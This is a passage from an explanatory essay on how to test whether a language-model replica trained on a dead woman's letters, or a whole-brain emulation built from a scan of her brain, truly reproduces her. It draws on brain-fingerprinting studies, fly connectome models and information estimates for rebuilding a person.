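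A replica can agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself, although Brunet treats her self-consistency as the upper limit on a clone's fidelity. Suppose the person gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions nine times in ten. Two sets of her answers will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both answers are the usual one, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when neither is). A replica that always gives her usual answer will agree with her 90% of the time. Dividing 90% by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of about 1.10. A perfect copy would vary its answers as she does and score 1, so a higher score suggests that the replica is more consistent than she is. The judge can check by asking the replica the same questions in two separate conversations and comparing its self-consistency with hers.

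Self-consistency also depends on what one measures. In Park and colleagues' study, people's scores on five broad personality traits correlated at 0.95 with their own scores two weeks later, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In games played for real money, people's choices on a scale from 0 to 1 differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so these games leave little room to show that a replica matches the individual better than an average does. A judge therefore needs a separate self-consistency figure for each kind of test.

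None of this helps much if nobody tested the woman twice while she was alive. The judge can look in her letters for questions she answered more than once, or use a figure measured in people like her, though her answers may have varied much more or less than theirs. Anyone who wants a replica of herself judged fairly should answer the same questions twice, some weeks apart, and withhold one set of answers from the builder.

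### Being nearest to her

Level 5 also requires the emulation to be more like the original brain than any other brain is. The natural test is to compare a candidate with a pool of people and see whether it matches the right one. The proportion of successes is the identification rate.

Neuroscientists have been running such tests on living people for more than a decade. An MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with brain activity. Researchers divide the brain into regions and calculate how strongly the signals from each pair of regions correlate. The table of these correlations is called a functional connectome, though it does not map synapses. *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* explains that a person is matched when her table correlates more strongly with the table from her own second scan than with anyone else's.

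In 2015 a team led by Emily Finn of Yale University tried this on 126 healthy young adults, using 268 brain regions, which form 35,778 pairs. Scientific American reported that the tables identified people with 94% accuracy, and 99% when the team used only the frontoparietal network, which helps to focus attention. *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints* (Larabi, Gell and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that correctly matched all 399 participants between two resting scans. When at least one scan came from a task, such as moving a hand, the functional connectome's average accuracy fell to 84%.

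Larabi and colleagues then tried a harder test, which is closer to the judge's position. Ordinary fingerprinting picks the nearest match from a pool that always includes the right person. That makes it a poor guide for the judge, because a candidate for being the dead woman may not match anyone. In the harder test, they trained software to decide whether two scans matched, and allowed it to find no match. When the software used the overall similarity of two functional connectomes, it matched almost nobody. When it used the differences between their individual entries, it found many correct matches but also many false ones. Measures of activity within small regions did better.

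A correct match requires little resemblance. In *Multimodal precision MRI of the individual human brain at ultra-high fields*, researchers scanned ten people three times each. Maps of the large fibre bundles in one person's brain correlated at 0.95 from scan to scan, while maps from different people correlated at 0.68. A copy that correlated with the original at 0.80 would be closer to her than the average stranger, and probably closer than anyone in a small pool, but still well short of the 0.95 between her own scans. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, found that as few as 40 of 64,620 functional connections could identify a person. An emulation could therefore pass an identification test based on those 40 connections even if all its others came from an average brain.

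The features that identify someone may also have little to do with her mind. Larabi and colleagues compared resting scans with scans taken while people held their breath, which changes blood flow. The functional connectome still identified 72% of people, and one local measure identified 99%, which suggests that blood vessels contribute to the fingerprint. *Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging* warns that the folds of the cortex could also make people identifiable in very fine-grained data. An emulation might therefore fail the match because it doesn't model the person's blood vessels, or pass because it models them well.

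An identification rate is hard to interpret without the size of the pool. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a method for forecasting how success falls as the pool grows. In its illustration, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Level 5 refers to any other brain, so its pool is several billion. The pool's composition also matters, since it is easier to tell the woman from a hundred strangers of all ages than from her two sisters.

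The direction of the comparison can change the result for the replica. Suppose the replica agrees with the woman on 70 answers, and no one else in the pool agrees with her on more than 68. The replica is then nearest to her, as level 5 would require of an emulation. But the replica tends to give common answers, so another woman with conventional opinions might agree with it on 78. A judge looking for the person most like the replica would then choose the other woman. Park and colleagues found something similar in replicas built only from demographic facts, which agreed more often with a model told nothing about the person than with the person. A judge should run the comparison both ways and report the results separately.

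A fingerprint test that records only whether a person's two scans matched doesn't show how close a failure was. As *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* points out, the test treats a person whose second scan ranked second among the possible matches the same as one whose second scan ranked last, so the rank is worth recording too.

### Choosing the reference date

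All these comparisons need a date, because a person changes between thirty and seventy. For the emulation, that is roughly the date of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose any information the brain held only as ongoing activity, so the emulation would probably not remember the time just before the scan. That gap shouldn't count against it. The tiny spines that hold many synapses can also change within hours or days, though most last for months.

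The replica does not represent her at a single date. The company trained it on forty years of letters, and if she left the Church at fifty, she wrote some of them as a believer and the rest as an unbeliever. A model that blends them may not resemble her at any time in her life. Brain fingerprints would not expose this error even in an emulation. According to *Using fingerprinting as a testbed*, identification stays fairly stable over several years, so a measure that identifies her at both sixty and sixty-five can't show which age the candidate resembles.

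The judge should choose the reference date according to what the candidate will be used for. If it will finish a person's novel, the judge should compare it with the person as she was while writing the novel. If it will be consulted on a medical decision, the right comparison is usually with her during the last period in which she could weigh such decisions. If she later developed dementia, an emulation might match her very accurately at death and still be the wrong one to consult. If the candidate will instruct her AI system, the document appointing it should name the date. In every case, the judge should settle the date before seeing any results, so that the company can't pick the year in which its replica does best.

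The test material should then come from near that date and be held-out data, which the builder never saw. If only older answers exist, Brunet's rule makes the benchmark her own variability over the same span. Suppose she would have repeated only 68 of her 100 answers after ten years, and the replica of her last year matches 66 of the old ones. Its normalised accuracy is 66/68, or 0.97, whereas dividing by her two-week figure of 80 would give 0.825. But if the generic baseline still matches 65, it is only three answers below her own consistency, and that gap is too small to measure how well a replica reproduces what is particular to her.

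### Three figures to report

Any claim of fidelity should state the reference date and give three figures. The first is the replica's agreement with the person divided by the person's self-consistency, which in the invented case is 70 divided by 80, or 0.875. The second is the replica's gain over the generic baseline, here one third of the available gap, with a warning that 100 questions are too few to rule out luck. The third is the identification rate, with the size and make-up of the pool. One match is not enough to calculate a rate, so the company would have to test many of its replicas, or divide the woman's questions into, say, twenty sets and count how many sets identify her.

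Sellers have an incentive to publish only the first figure. A buyer can work out the second by asking how the same language model scores without the letters.

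## Testing an emulation's structure against the brain

Agreement scores don't show how a candidate arrives at its answers. This hardly matters for the data-built replica, because nobody claims that a language model works as the woman's brain did. But the technicians who built the emulation claim that it works roughly as her brain did. To test that claim, the judge has to ask whether their scan recorded the features that affected what her brain did, whether those features were enough to determine what it would do, and whether the finished model does the same.

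### Did the scan record the right things?

Every scan leaves something out, so the builders assume that details below a certain size don't matter. They are right if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call "scale separation", meaning that its large-scale behavior isn't sensitive to what happens at much smaller scales. In a computer chip, for example, the voltages fluctuate constantly, but a program depends only on whether each voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, so one can copy the program without copying the fluctuations. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, so nobody can predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones.

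Nobody knows where the cut-off lies in a brain, or whether there is one. It might lie at the synapse, if a simple rule for how each synapse passes on signals could replace the chemistry inside it, or lower, at the concentrations of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off above the single neuron is less likely, and the experiments in which stimulating one neuron influenced a decision also count against it. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

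At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala proposed a ladder of detail, which the roadmap adapts. Its numbers are unrelated to the success levels, so calling them "rungs" helps avoid confusion.

| Rung | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, joined in the pattern common to the species |
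| 3. Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
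| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behavior of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, workshop participants leaned towards rungs 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from rungs 8 and 9. For copying an individual, Fiala thought rung 4 was probably the minimum, while others said rung 5. These were a small group's guesses in 2007, but the judge can reasonably start from them. If the technicians built her emulation at rung 3, they averaged away the timing of individual signals, and most of that group would have expected the emulation to lose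 her individuality.

The workshop also agreed that such models would need a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, meaning that each point in an image would be five nanometres across and each slice of brain 50 nanometres thick. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less, so nobody could trace them in a much coarser scan. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain scanned at 10 nanometres in every direction, with points of about the same volume, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). With that much data, the technicians have probably compressed their images, and the judge should ask what they discarded.

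A scan fine enough to trace the wiring isn't enough to put a model on rung 5 or 6. Those rungs also need ion channels and chemical concentrations, which electron microscopy mostly misses. In expansion microscopy, an alternative, researchers swell the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve it, and attach labels to particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres for the best versions. A judge might reasonably prefer an expansion microscopy scan to a sharper electron microscopy scan if it shows which receptors each synapse had.

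#### Where memories are stored

Most obviously, the scan must capture the woman's memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details.

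A majority in the survey also said that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, so a connectome alone may not be enough. This is compatible with the previous answer. A synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, so even if memories are stored in synaptic strengths, measuring those strengths may require looking at molecules.

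The respondents were also much less confident about emulation than about storage. For an ideally preserved brain, with recordings available only from other members of the species, their median estimate was a 40% chance that one could in theory build an emulation reproducing the original's long-term memory behavior. With recordings from the same animal's brain cells, the median rose to 62%. A company that cites the 70.5% as support for its emulation is therefore citing a result about storage.

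These are opinions, and the respondents were deeply split. Asked how likely it was that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, they gave a median answer of 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists the survey reached and 7.3% of the conference group responded. Some who agreed with the statement about synapses added comments such as "wild speculation".

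#### What preservation has to keep

A brain preserved for scanning is usually judged by whether its connections remain traceable, meaning that someone could follow each neuron's branches through the tissue to the synapses at their ends. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically before storing it in the cold, has met this standard in laboratory animals. Scientists also expect it to keep proteins and other molecules in place. The procedure stops all electrical activity in the brain and lets the chemical gradients that power this activity dissipate.

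Losing the brain's electrical activity is probably tolerable. *Structural brain preservation* cites deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation. This activity stops for a time, yet the patient's long-term memory and personality survive without major damage, so they must be stored in something that doesn't depend on continuous activity. This isn't evidence that traceable connections are enough, though, because the patient's brain also keeps its receptors, ion channels and everything else that a wiring map leaves out. Traceability is best treated as a minimum, because technicians who can't trace a person's connections have to guess at them, and a brain with traceable connections may still have lost other things that mattered.

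Her brain may not have met even the minimum. The survey asked people to assume ideal conditions, but after an ordinary death, blood stops flowing some time before preservation can begin, and cells may die and synapses may disappear in the meantime. Cold also affects synapses. In mature neurons from the hippocampus, synaptic spines vanish at low temperatures and reappear in the same places on rewarming, so a scan of a chilled brain might lack synapses that the living brain would have restored. The judge needs to know how long after death the technicians fixed her brain and how cold it was by then.

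#### Chemistry outside the wiring

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that wiring alone could ever be enough. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which a connectome omits, can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to such effects. Hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs influence aggression, and drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections.

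He concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. Consciousness may depend on the brain's particular biology, in which case a computer copy would lack it. Or it may depend on functions below the level of the neuron, in which case builders need far more data than a connectome holds. He thinks the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future if they had to copy the brain molecule for molecule.

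No structural test can settle the first possibility. The second is a serious objection to counting a bare connectome as a person, but a less serious one to the 2008 roadmap, whose preferred levels of detail already include neurotransmitters and the states they produce. There are several levels between a wiring diagram and a molecule-for-molecule copy. A sedated woman is still the same woman, so the point about drugs doesn't show that an emulation must preserve whatever chemical state she was in when she died. The emulation does have to react to a sedative as she would have, which requires her receptors as well as her wiring.

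### Does the structure determine the function?

Koene objects that even an excellent scan of the brain's structure may not reveal how strong each synapse is or how excitable each neuron is. A study of lobsters shows how much these properties can vary when the structure is the same.

A small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach nervous system produces a steady three-phase rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible versions, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 fell within the normal range for lobsters on every feature.

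The circuits that succeeded had very little else in common. In one pair with almost the same rhythm, every setting that Prinz and colleagues compared differed by a factor of at least three. When different settings produce the same activity, this is called degeneracy. But one of the seven synapses had to be weak in nearly every successful circuit. Some settings therefore matter much more than others, and builders can't tell which from a wiring diagram.

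In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich dispute how far such a database of simulations can show whether real circuits vary this widely. But the judge's difficulty remains even if all lobsters turn out to be much alike, because a builder with only the recorded rhythm would have hundreds of thousands of candidate circuits and no way to pick the lobster's own.

Prinz and colleagues also found something more worrying for an emulation built from a scan. When they kept all the synaptic strengths fixed and changed only the neurons' internal properties, the circuits produced very different rhythms, and some failed to produce the lobster's rhythm at all. So an emulation built from a perfect record of her synapses could still behave nothing like her brain.

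#### What recording adds

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in larger networks. At the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), Beiran described an artificial "teacher" network representing the brain and a "student" network trained to reproduce its activity. The student was given the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons and synapses. The wiring alone was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can indicate which neurons would be most useful to record. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) present this as a way to combine wiring maps with recordings when the physiology of each cell is unknown.

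This is encouraging for someone who is still alive and can have electrodes implanted, but it comes from an easy case. The student had the teacher's exact wiring, and only the settings were unknown. A map of a real brain contains errors, and the equations for its neurons are approximations.

#### Why stimulation helps

Passive recording can fail to distinguish a stronger synapse from a more excitable neuron. Suppose neuron A sends signals to neuron B, and B's response equals A's activity multiplied by the strength of the synapse and by B's excitability. If a researcher sees one unit of activity in A followed by six units in B, the synapse might have strength 2 and B excitability 3, or they might be 1 and 6. Recording more of B's responses to A won't settle which is right, because in both cases B's response is always six times A's activity.

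Now the researcher bypasses the synapse and stimulates B directly with one unit, and B responds with three. Its excitability is therefore 3, so the synapse has strength 2. A model with the other pair of values would have responded correctly to every signal from A, but twice as strongly as it should to signals from other neurons. An emulation of a person with this kind of error might behave normally at home but overreact around unfamiliar people.

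Stimulation can also show whether one neuron drives another. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because an unrecorded third neuron drives both. If a researcher activates the first and the second stays silent, the first doesn't drive it. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using the wiring map to choose which neurons to stimulate, usually with light in animals whose neurons have been genetically altered to respond to it. The result would be an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a way of estimating these influences that remains reliable when unrecorded neurons are also active.

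Nobody can stimulate the dead woman's neurons to measure the missing values, so the judge has to ask how much those values matter. The technicians could build twenty emulations from her scan, each with different settings that fit the scan equally well, and ask each one whether to sell the house. If all twenty refuse, the uncertainty makes no difference to that decision. If eleven refuse and nine agree, the scan doesn't determine the answer, and even a firm refusal from a single emulation would depend as much on the technicians' choice of settings as on her.

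#### Filling the gaps with a task

Builders can also find the missing values by training the model on a task the brain must have been able to do. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Models with the full connectome but random settings for cells and synapses correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion they preferred. Models that were also trained on a visual task predicted both well. Training couldn't replace the full connectome, because trained models given only which types of cell connect to which predicted activity poorly.

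This works because every fly needs to see motion. A builder could similarly train a human emulation to recognise faces and follow a conversation. That would bring it closer to a functioning human, but it wouldn't restore the woman's knowledge of particular faces. Like values borrowed from other people's brains, values found by training move an emulation from level 5 towards level 4.

### Does the running model behave as the brain did?

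Builders can test a running model in four ways. They can fit it to some of the brain recordings and see whether it predicts the rest. They can stimulate or silence the same neurons in the brain and the model, and compare the effects. They can connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with the original's. And they can give the model and the original the same experience and see whether they learn the same thing.

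Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have begun to build standard benchmarks for predicting brain activity, but that the field still lacks agreed criteria for the whole set. They want tests to cover embodied behavior and controlled disturbances as well as activity prediction. The example of neurons A and B shows why, since a model with the wrong settings can pass any number of tests under the conditions its builders fitted it to.

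Most of these tests came too late for the woman, but her medical notes might record other disturbances, such as a common sedative that made her agitated or a course of steroids that left her sleepless and quarrelsome. If her emulation models the relevant chemistry, the technicians can simulate the same drug and see whether the emulation reacts as she did. They should choose an unusual reaction, because anyone's emulation should become drowsy on a normal sleeping pill.

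#### The fruit fly

These tests have gone furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a working model based on the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, about 140,000 neurons. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that little else went into it. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing. The strength of the connection between two neurons was the number of synapses between them multiplied by a single constant, which the group found by trial and error.

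When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model fly brain, signals spread through the network and produced the activity for feeding. According to Asimov Press, the patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model also reproduced grooming. This is evidence that a good deal of a fly brain's function can be inferred from its structure. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't learn.

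In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model in a virtual body. The fly follows a trail of taste towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the company had announced the model as an "uploaded" fly brain.

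Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a real fly's brain, and its engineers manually set how strongly each affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The visual system was running, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affected behavior. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

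Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, because the brain model influenced when the fly turned, groomed and fed, while trained controllers produced the lifelike walking that most impresses viewers. Viewers therefore can't conclude from the video that the brain model could produce the walking itself.

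#### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading lifelike walking can be. They connected a virtual fly to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, and assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then placed an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by trial and error to reproduce the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically.

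Brunton and colleagues deliberately built something they call scientifically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argue that randomly connected neurons could have worked as well as the worm connectome. In The Transmitter's report, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga raised the same possibility about Eon's walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to say that the fly was not "a full blown copy". The criticism is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the 2024 model had already produced the activity for both without a body or any trained controllers.

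A judge can use the sphinx as a control. The technicians should replace the woman's connectome with a scrambled one, keep everything else the same, and rerun the tests, then repeat the process with another person's connectome. If the scrambled version still talks sensibly, its coherence comes from something other than the wiring. If the version with the other person's connectome still sounds like the woman, the resemblance doesn't come from her wiring either.

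Turning simulated brain activity into speech is difficult, so technicians might be tempted to train a language model on the person's letters to do it. The "emulation" would then be partly a data-built replica, and nobody could detect this from a conversation.

#### Why the popular demonstrations aren't uploads

In September 2026, the release of a new map set off a wave of similar projects. The Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, had mapped the central nervous system of a male fly, including the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The cord carries commands to the body and sensations back, and Eon's brain model did not include it. Because the new map covers both brain and cord, builders have to invent much less of the connection between brain and body. Videos soon showed the virtual fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running the shooter Doom and trading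 cryptocurrency.

Mineault looked at the fly emulation projects whose code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the projects don't complete the path from sensation through the brain to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single track, couldn't manage others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or altered the connectome by training, and Mineault writes that in these cases "the connectome is beside the point". The fly connectome, like every wiring map, also leaves out the strength and timing of each synapse.

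The Beat Saber fly performs well on the one case its maker chose and badly on the next. A judge can look for the same failure in a human candidate. If a company demonstrates the woman's emulation with a single rehearsed conversation, it has given little evidence of how the emulation would handle other conversations.

### Has anyone copied an individual fly?

None of these models has reproduced a particular fly. Flies differ from one another, and the Asimov Press article describes them as having idiosyncratic "personalities", but the modeled behaviors, feeding and grooming, are common to all healthy flies. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues likewise note that the 2024 model reproduced instinct, not an individual's memory. These models are partial steps towards success level 4, and nobody has tested them for level 5.

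The wiring in the 2024 model came from one real fly, but the model's builders could only compare it with other flies, because nobody had recorded that fly's habits or brain activity before it died. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data on structure and function from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Because the model's neurons are uniform, anything individual in it would also have to come from the wiring alone.

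An experiment could test whether a scan captures what an animal has learned, with a few additions to Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of training the animal before scanning it. Researchers could take ten flies and toss a coin for each to decide whether it will learn to avoid odour A or odour B. They would film each fly, record what they can of its brain activity, and then scan it. Another team, which doesn't know how the coins fell, would build ten emulations and test which odour each avoids. By luck alone, all ten would be right about once in a thousand attempts, and eight or more about once in eighteen. If the emulations did much better than luck, the scans would have captured something the flies had learned.

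Even then, a success in flies would give only limited support to an emulation of a woman. Mineault observes that fly brains vary little from fly to fly and that wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals. A method that assigns every neuron the same properties can reproduce much of the behaviour that comes from inborn wiring, but most of what the woman's relatives want to recognise in the emulation is something she learned.

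### How much of her body does it need?

Sandberg and Bostrom assume "brain-centredness", which means that accurate behavior requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. Mandelbaum, despite his doubts, agrees that the body is a minor obstacle. He reasons that anyone who could copy a whole brain would find it comparatively easy to give the copy senses, movement and some objects to interact with.

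The fly research suggests that this is too optimistic. Eon describes the brain-body link as one of the hardest parts of the project, and Brunton and colleagues argue that an unrealistic link makes the whole model meaningless, even if the brain and body are each accurate. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes distributed local circuits that together coordinate behavior, which challenges the idea of centralised control. If part of the control lies outside the brain, a perfect brain scan will miss it.

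Mandelbaum's own argument about hormones is also hard to reconcile with his confidence. The adrenal glands and sex organs are outside the brain. If the hormones they produce shape a person's aggression, then an emulation needs a supply of those hormones, at the right times and in the right amounts, as well as senses and limbs.

A generic body might do, as long as it sends her brain the kinds of signals it used to receive, so the technicians would not necessarily have to simulate her liver cell by cell. The dispute is about how much of the person would be lost with a generic body. Her brain had decades to adapt to her particular ears and hands, and perhaps to a bad back. If the pain suddenly stopped, she might be more patient than her children remember, which would make her less like their mother even if they preferred the change.

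The judge can test how much the choice of body matters by having the technicians run the same emulation in several plausible bodies, with and without her arthritis, and with stress hormones at the level typical of her age and at a lower level. If it gives the same instructions about her will in all of them, the choice of body matters little for that use. If it forgives her brother in one body and disinherits him in another, the technicians will have to find out which body was more like hers, which will require her medical records as well as her brain.

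## Whether writings and recordings contain enough to rebuild a person

The structural tests don't apply to the replica. The judge has to ask the more basic question of whether forty years of letters and a box of recordings contain enough information to rebuild the woman. A better language model may find more in this material than an older one did, but it can't recover a fact that left no trace there.

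### Sandberg's estimate

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, doubts that anyone could rebuild a person from stored emails, life recordings, personality quizzes and a genome. In *How many persons can there be* (2012), he tried to calculate how much information this would need. He assumed the builder had unlimited computing power, so that only a lack of information could cause failure.

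He measured information in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart. Picking one item out of N therefore takes log₂(N) bits. The calculation has five steps:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which could form about 5 × 10²¹ different pairs. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. To describe the wiring, one has to say which pairs have a synapse. Naming a single pair takes 72 bits, but the order of the list doesn't matter, and this saves about 48 bits per synapse. The total is about 23.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 23.7 petabits. Sandberg gives 23.
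3. Many slightly different brains would be the same person for practical purposes. Sandberg assumes that any brain with 90% of her connections would do, which reduces the total by about 3.2 petabits.
4. That leaves 20.5 petabits, which he rounds to 20.
5. If she reveals 10,000 bits about herself every second, day and night, 20 petabits will take her 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years.

Sandberg's arithmetic is correct apart from two details. He says that each neuron has "a few thousand" connections, but his 10¹⁵ synapses require ten thousand. With three thousand each, the wiring in step 2 would take about 7.6 petabits. He also says that fitting the job into a human lifetime would require tens of megabits per second, but about 8 megabits per second for 80 years would be enough. Neither correction brings the total close to the amount of information people reveal.

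A rate of 10,000 bits per second is very generous. Sandberg gets a few thousand by assuming that a person twitches all of her roughly 639 muscles ten times a second and that every twitch carries information about her mind. Written English carries only about one bit per character, and conversation a few bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, a person would take about 63 million years to produce 20 petabits.

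### The assumption that matters most

The 90% tolerance seems to be the weak point, because nobody knows how many connections a brain can lose before the person becomes someone else. Sandberg defends the figure by noting that many brain diseases go unnoticed until a few tens of percent of the neurons in the affected areas have died, but he admits that a small loss in the wrong place can have large effects.

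But loosening the tolerance doesn't help the builder much. Suppose that a brain with only 10% of the woman's connections would still be her. The builder would then need about 1.8 petabits, which is 5,600 years of output at Sandberg's generous rate. Two brains wired at random would share only about one connection in five million, so even a 10% match is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the builder needs a great deal of information to produce one.

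The result depends much more on treating every possible wiring as equally likely. Almost none of the wirings Sandberg counts would make a working brain, let alone a human one. Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. If each neuron's ten thousand connections could go only to the nearest hundred thousand neurons, describing the wiring would take about 3.6 petabits instead of 23.7. Every other regularity that human brains share would reduce the total further. Nobody knows how much would remain after accounting for all of them, so 20 petabits is closer to an upper limit on the information in her wiring than to a measurement of what made her different from other people.

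Recording what went into a person, instead of what came out, would not capture how her experiences changed her. The recording could be large enough, since Sandberg guesses that the senses deliver at most 200 megabits per second, which over 80 years comes to 25 times the 20 petabits he needs. But two programs can receive the same input and store quite different things, and babies already differ in personality before they have had much experience. A builder would therefore also need to know what her brain was like at the start, and Sandberg calculates that this brings back the original problem.

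### How much of a person is particular to her?

Critics of such estimates argue that most of what a brain holds is the same in everyone. This argument appears in discussions of lifelogging, the practice of continuously recording one's own life. In the blog post *The case for lifelogging as life extension*, Matthew Barnett proposes lifelogging as a supplement to cryonics, the cold storage of a dead person in the hope of later revival. He thinks text, audio and video could help fill the gaps in a damaged brain, an idea that goes back to Robert Ettinger, the originator of cryonics.

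A commenter on Barnett's post takes the idea much further, arguing that a large part of the brain stores what it has learned about the world and the body, which any functioning human has to learn and which has little to do with personal identity. On this view, people differ from one another in more superficial ways, such as their preferences, personality and autobiography, and recovering those differences should be far easier than the size of a brain suggests.

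The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out the fullest version of this case in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* He concedes that if a person were as complex as the 8,000 terabytes the roadmap allows for a model of the brain's spiking neurons, rebuilding her from records would be hopeless. Somebody who typed through every waking minute of her life would produce only about 22 gigabytes. But he thinks a person's true complexity is far lower. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tested how much people retained from reading and from looking at pictures, and extrapolated to about 1.4 billion bits after 70 years. That is about one fourteen-millionth of Sandberg's 20 petabits.

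This makes rebuilding a person from records conceivable, but it doesn't make the woman's letters sufficient. Suppose she wrote two 500-word letters every week for forty years. That is about two million words, or 12 million characters. At one bit per character, the letters contain 12 million bits, less than 1% of Landauer's total. Even very prolific authors leave only a small fraction of that total. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) estimated how much distinct information famous authors left behind by compressing their collected works, which removes most of the repetition. Lenin's 43,000 pages shrank to 8.8 megabytes, or about 70 million bits, which is 5% of Landauer's figure. Lenin left 60% more text than Jules Verne but only about 30% more after compression, which suggests that additional text adds less new information as an archive grows.

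Landauer's total somewhat overstates what the letters would need to supply, because it includes much that the woman had in common with other people, such as the meanings of words. But it also omits things that his tests didn't measure, such as how quickly she lost her temper and whom she trusted. Nobody has measured how much information was unique to her.

The two sides also estimate different things. Sandberg estimates how much information it would take to specify a brain wired nearly like hers, while the commenter and Gwern estimate how much it would take to specify someone who remembers and behaves as she did. Two people can store their knowledge of what a dog is in completely different synapses, so a builder who cares only about behavior can ignore such differences. If the commenter and Gwern are right, a builder could produce a good simulation of her, but not an emulation, from a modest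 amount of information.

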